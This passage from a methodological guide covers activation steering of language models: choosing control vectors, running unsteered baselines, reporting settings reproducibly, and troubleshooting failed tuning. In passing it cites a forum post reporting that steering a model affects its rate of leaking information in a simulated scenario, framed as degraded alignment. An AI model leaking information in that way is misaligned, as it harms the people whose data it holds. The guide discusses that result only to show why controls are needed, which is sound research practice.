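They changed the rule for this check after seeing some results. The original rule required answers of roughly normal length but didn't specify a unit, and French takes more tokens than English to say the same thing. Qwen failed when they counted tokens and passed when they counted characters. The new rule tested for clean French and coherence instead. They published the verdict under all three readings. Llama failed each time, so the change did not decide its result.

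### Choosing the controls

Besides random vectors of equal length, Raj tested two stricter controls. One was vectors computed from the same examples, but with the two answers randomly swapped within pairs. The other was random vectors scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three controls had effects near zero, far below those of the real vectors.

One random vector is not enough as a control. A forum post, *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, reports scores for leaking information in a simulated scenario. With the intended vector, the score was 0.72 at a strength of −0.1 and 0.88 at 0.1. With a single random vector, the scores at those strengths were 0.78 and 0.62, an equally large gap in the other direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, published their seeds and reported how much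 the result depended on which vectors were drawn. In its main condition, the standardized effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06.

Vectors for unrelated topics are a less certain control because they may carry meaning of their own. According to gentic.news, a replication study on the open-weight model GLM-5 casts doubt on whether they are neutral.

Reversing the sign of the coefficient tests whether the behaviour follows the steering direction. If both signs change the score in the same way, damage to the output is a likely cause, although a score already near its minimum or maximum can only move one way.

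The unsteered baseline should run through the same code as the steered runs, with a coefficient of zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this because separate software had produced the original answers, and differences between the two systems could have been mistaken for an effect of steering.

A written instruction is often the hardest baseline for steering to beat. In the Gemma 3 27B results from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the best steering setting had higher utility than the average of five written prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts, but it beat the best of the five for only 3. In the role study, steering alone at best matched a role prompt.

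Separate test prompts matter for all of these comparisons. GRACE's reported utilities come from the same 100 questions its optimizer used, so its best scores are probably a little too high.

### Reporting a setting so that others can reproduce it

A layer number and a coefficient are not enough. A reproducible description includes:

- the exact model, chat template, sampling temperature and maximum reply length
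- whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, and whether the code adds the vector before or after the layer
- which tokens receive the vector during prefill and during decoding
- how the vector was built, its length, and the typical activation norm where the code adds it
- every layer and strength tested, the selection rule, and the number of prompts used for building, tuning and testing
- the judge model and its full instructions
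- the results of the controls.

The judge belongs on the list because it can change which setting is chosen. The GRACE researchers had three judge models score the same replies from Gemma 3 27B. The best setting was the same under all three judges for 9 of the 20 concepts, and different under each judge for 4.

Recent papers vary in how they report steering settings. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues give the activation norms, state that steering begins only after the first generated token, and release their code, vectors, prompts and judge instructions. Raj reports relative strength alongside the raw coefficient. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* lists the best layer and coefficient for every concept and model, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* reports a strength of 1 at layers 15 to 20 for one vector and 16 to 21 for the other. Coefficients like these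 are hard to reuse without the vectors' lengths. A laboratory's own units can be just as hard to transfer, as Louapre found with Anthropic's.

### When tuning goes wrong

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No effect at any strength | the code misses the intended tokens, or the vector is poor | count the steered positions, then test an easy vector such as one for French |
| Text breaks before the behaviour appears | the vector contains unrelated content, or the code steers too many tokens | rebuild the vector from more varied examples, or stop steering the prompt |
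| The best setting is at the edge of the grid | the range is too narrow | extend the range in that direction |
| One setting is far better than its neighbours | noise, or a narrow peak | repeat it on new prompts, then test closer values |
| High target score but strange text | the judge rewards isolated words | read a sample and tighten the judge's instructions |
| Random vectors work almost as well | the strength is high enough to damage the output | lower the strength and use more random vectors |
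| Good results in tuning, poor results in testing | too few tuning prompts, or prompts of a different kind | tune on more prompts that resemble the final use, then test on a fresh set |
| Good results in tests, broken text in use | higher temperature or longer replies | repeat the strength sweep with the final sampling settings |
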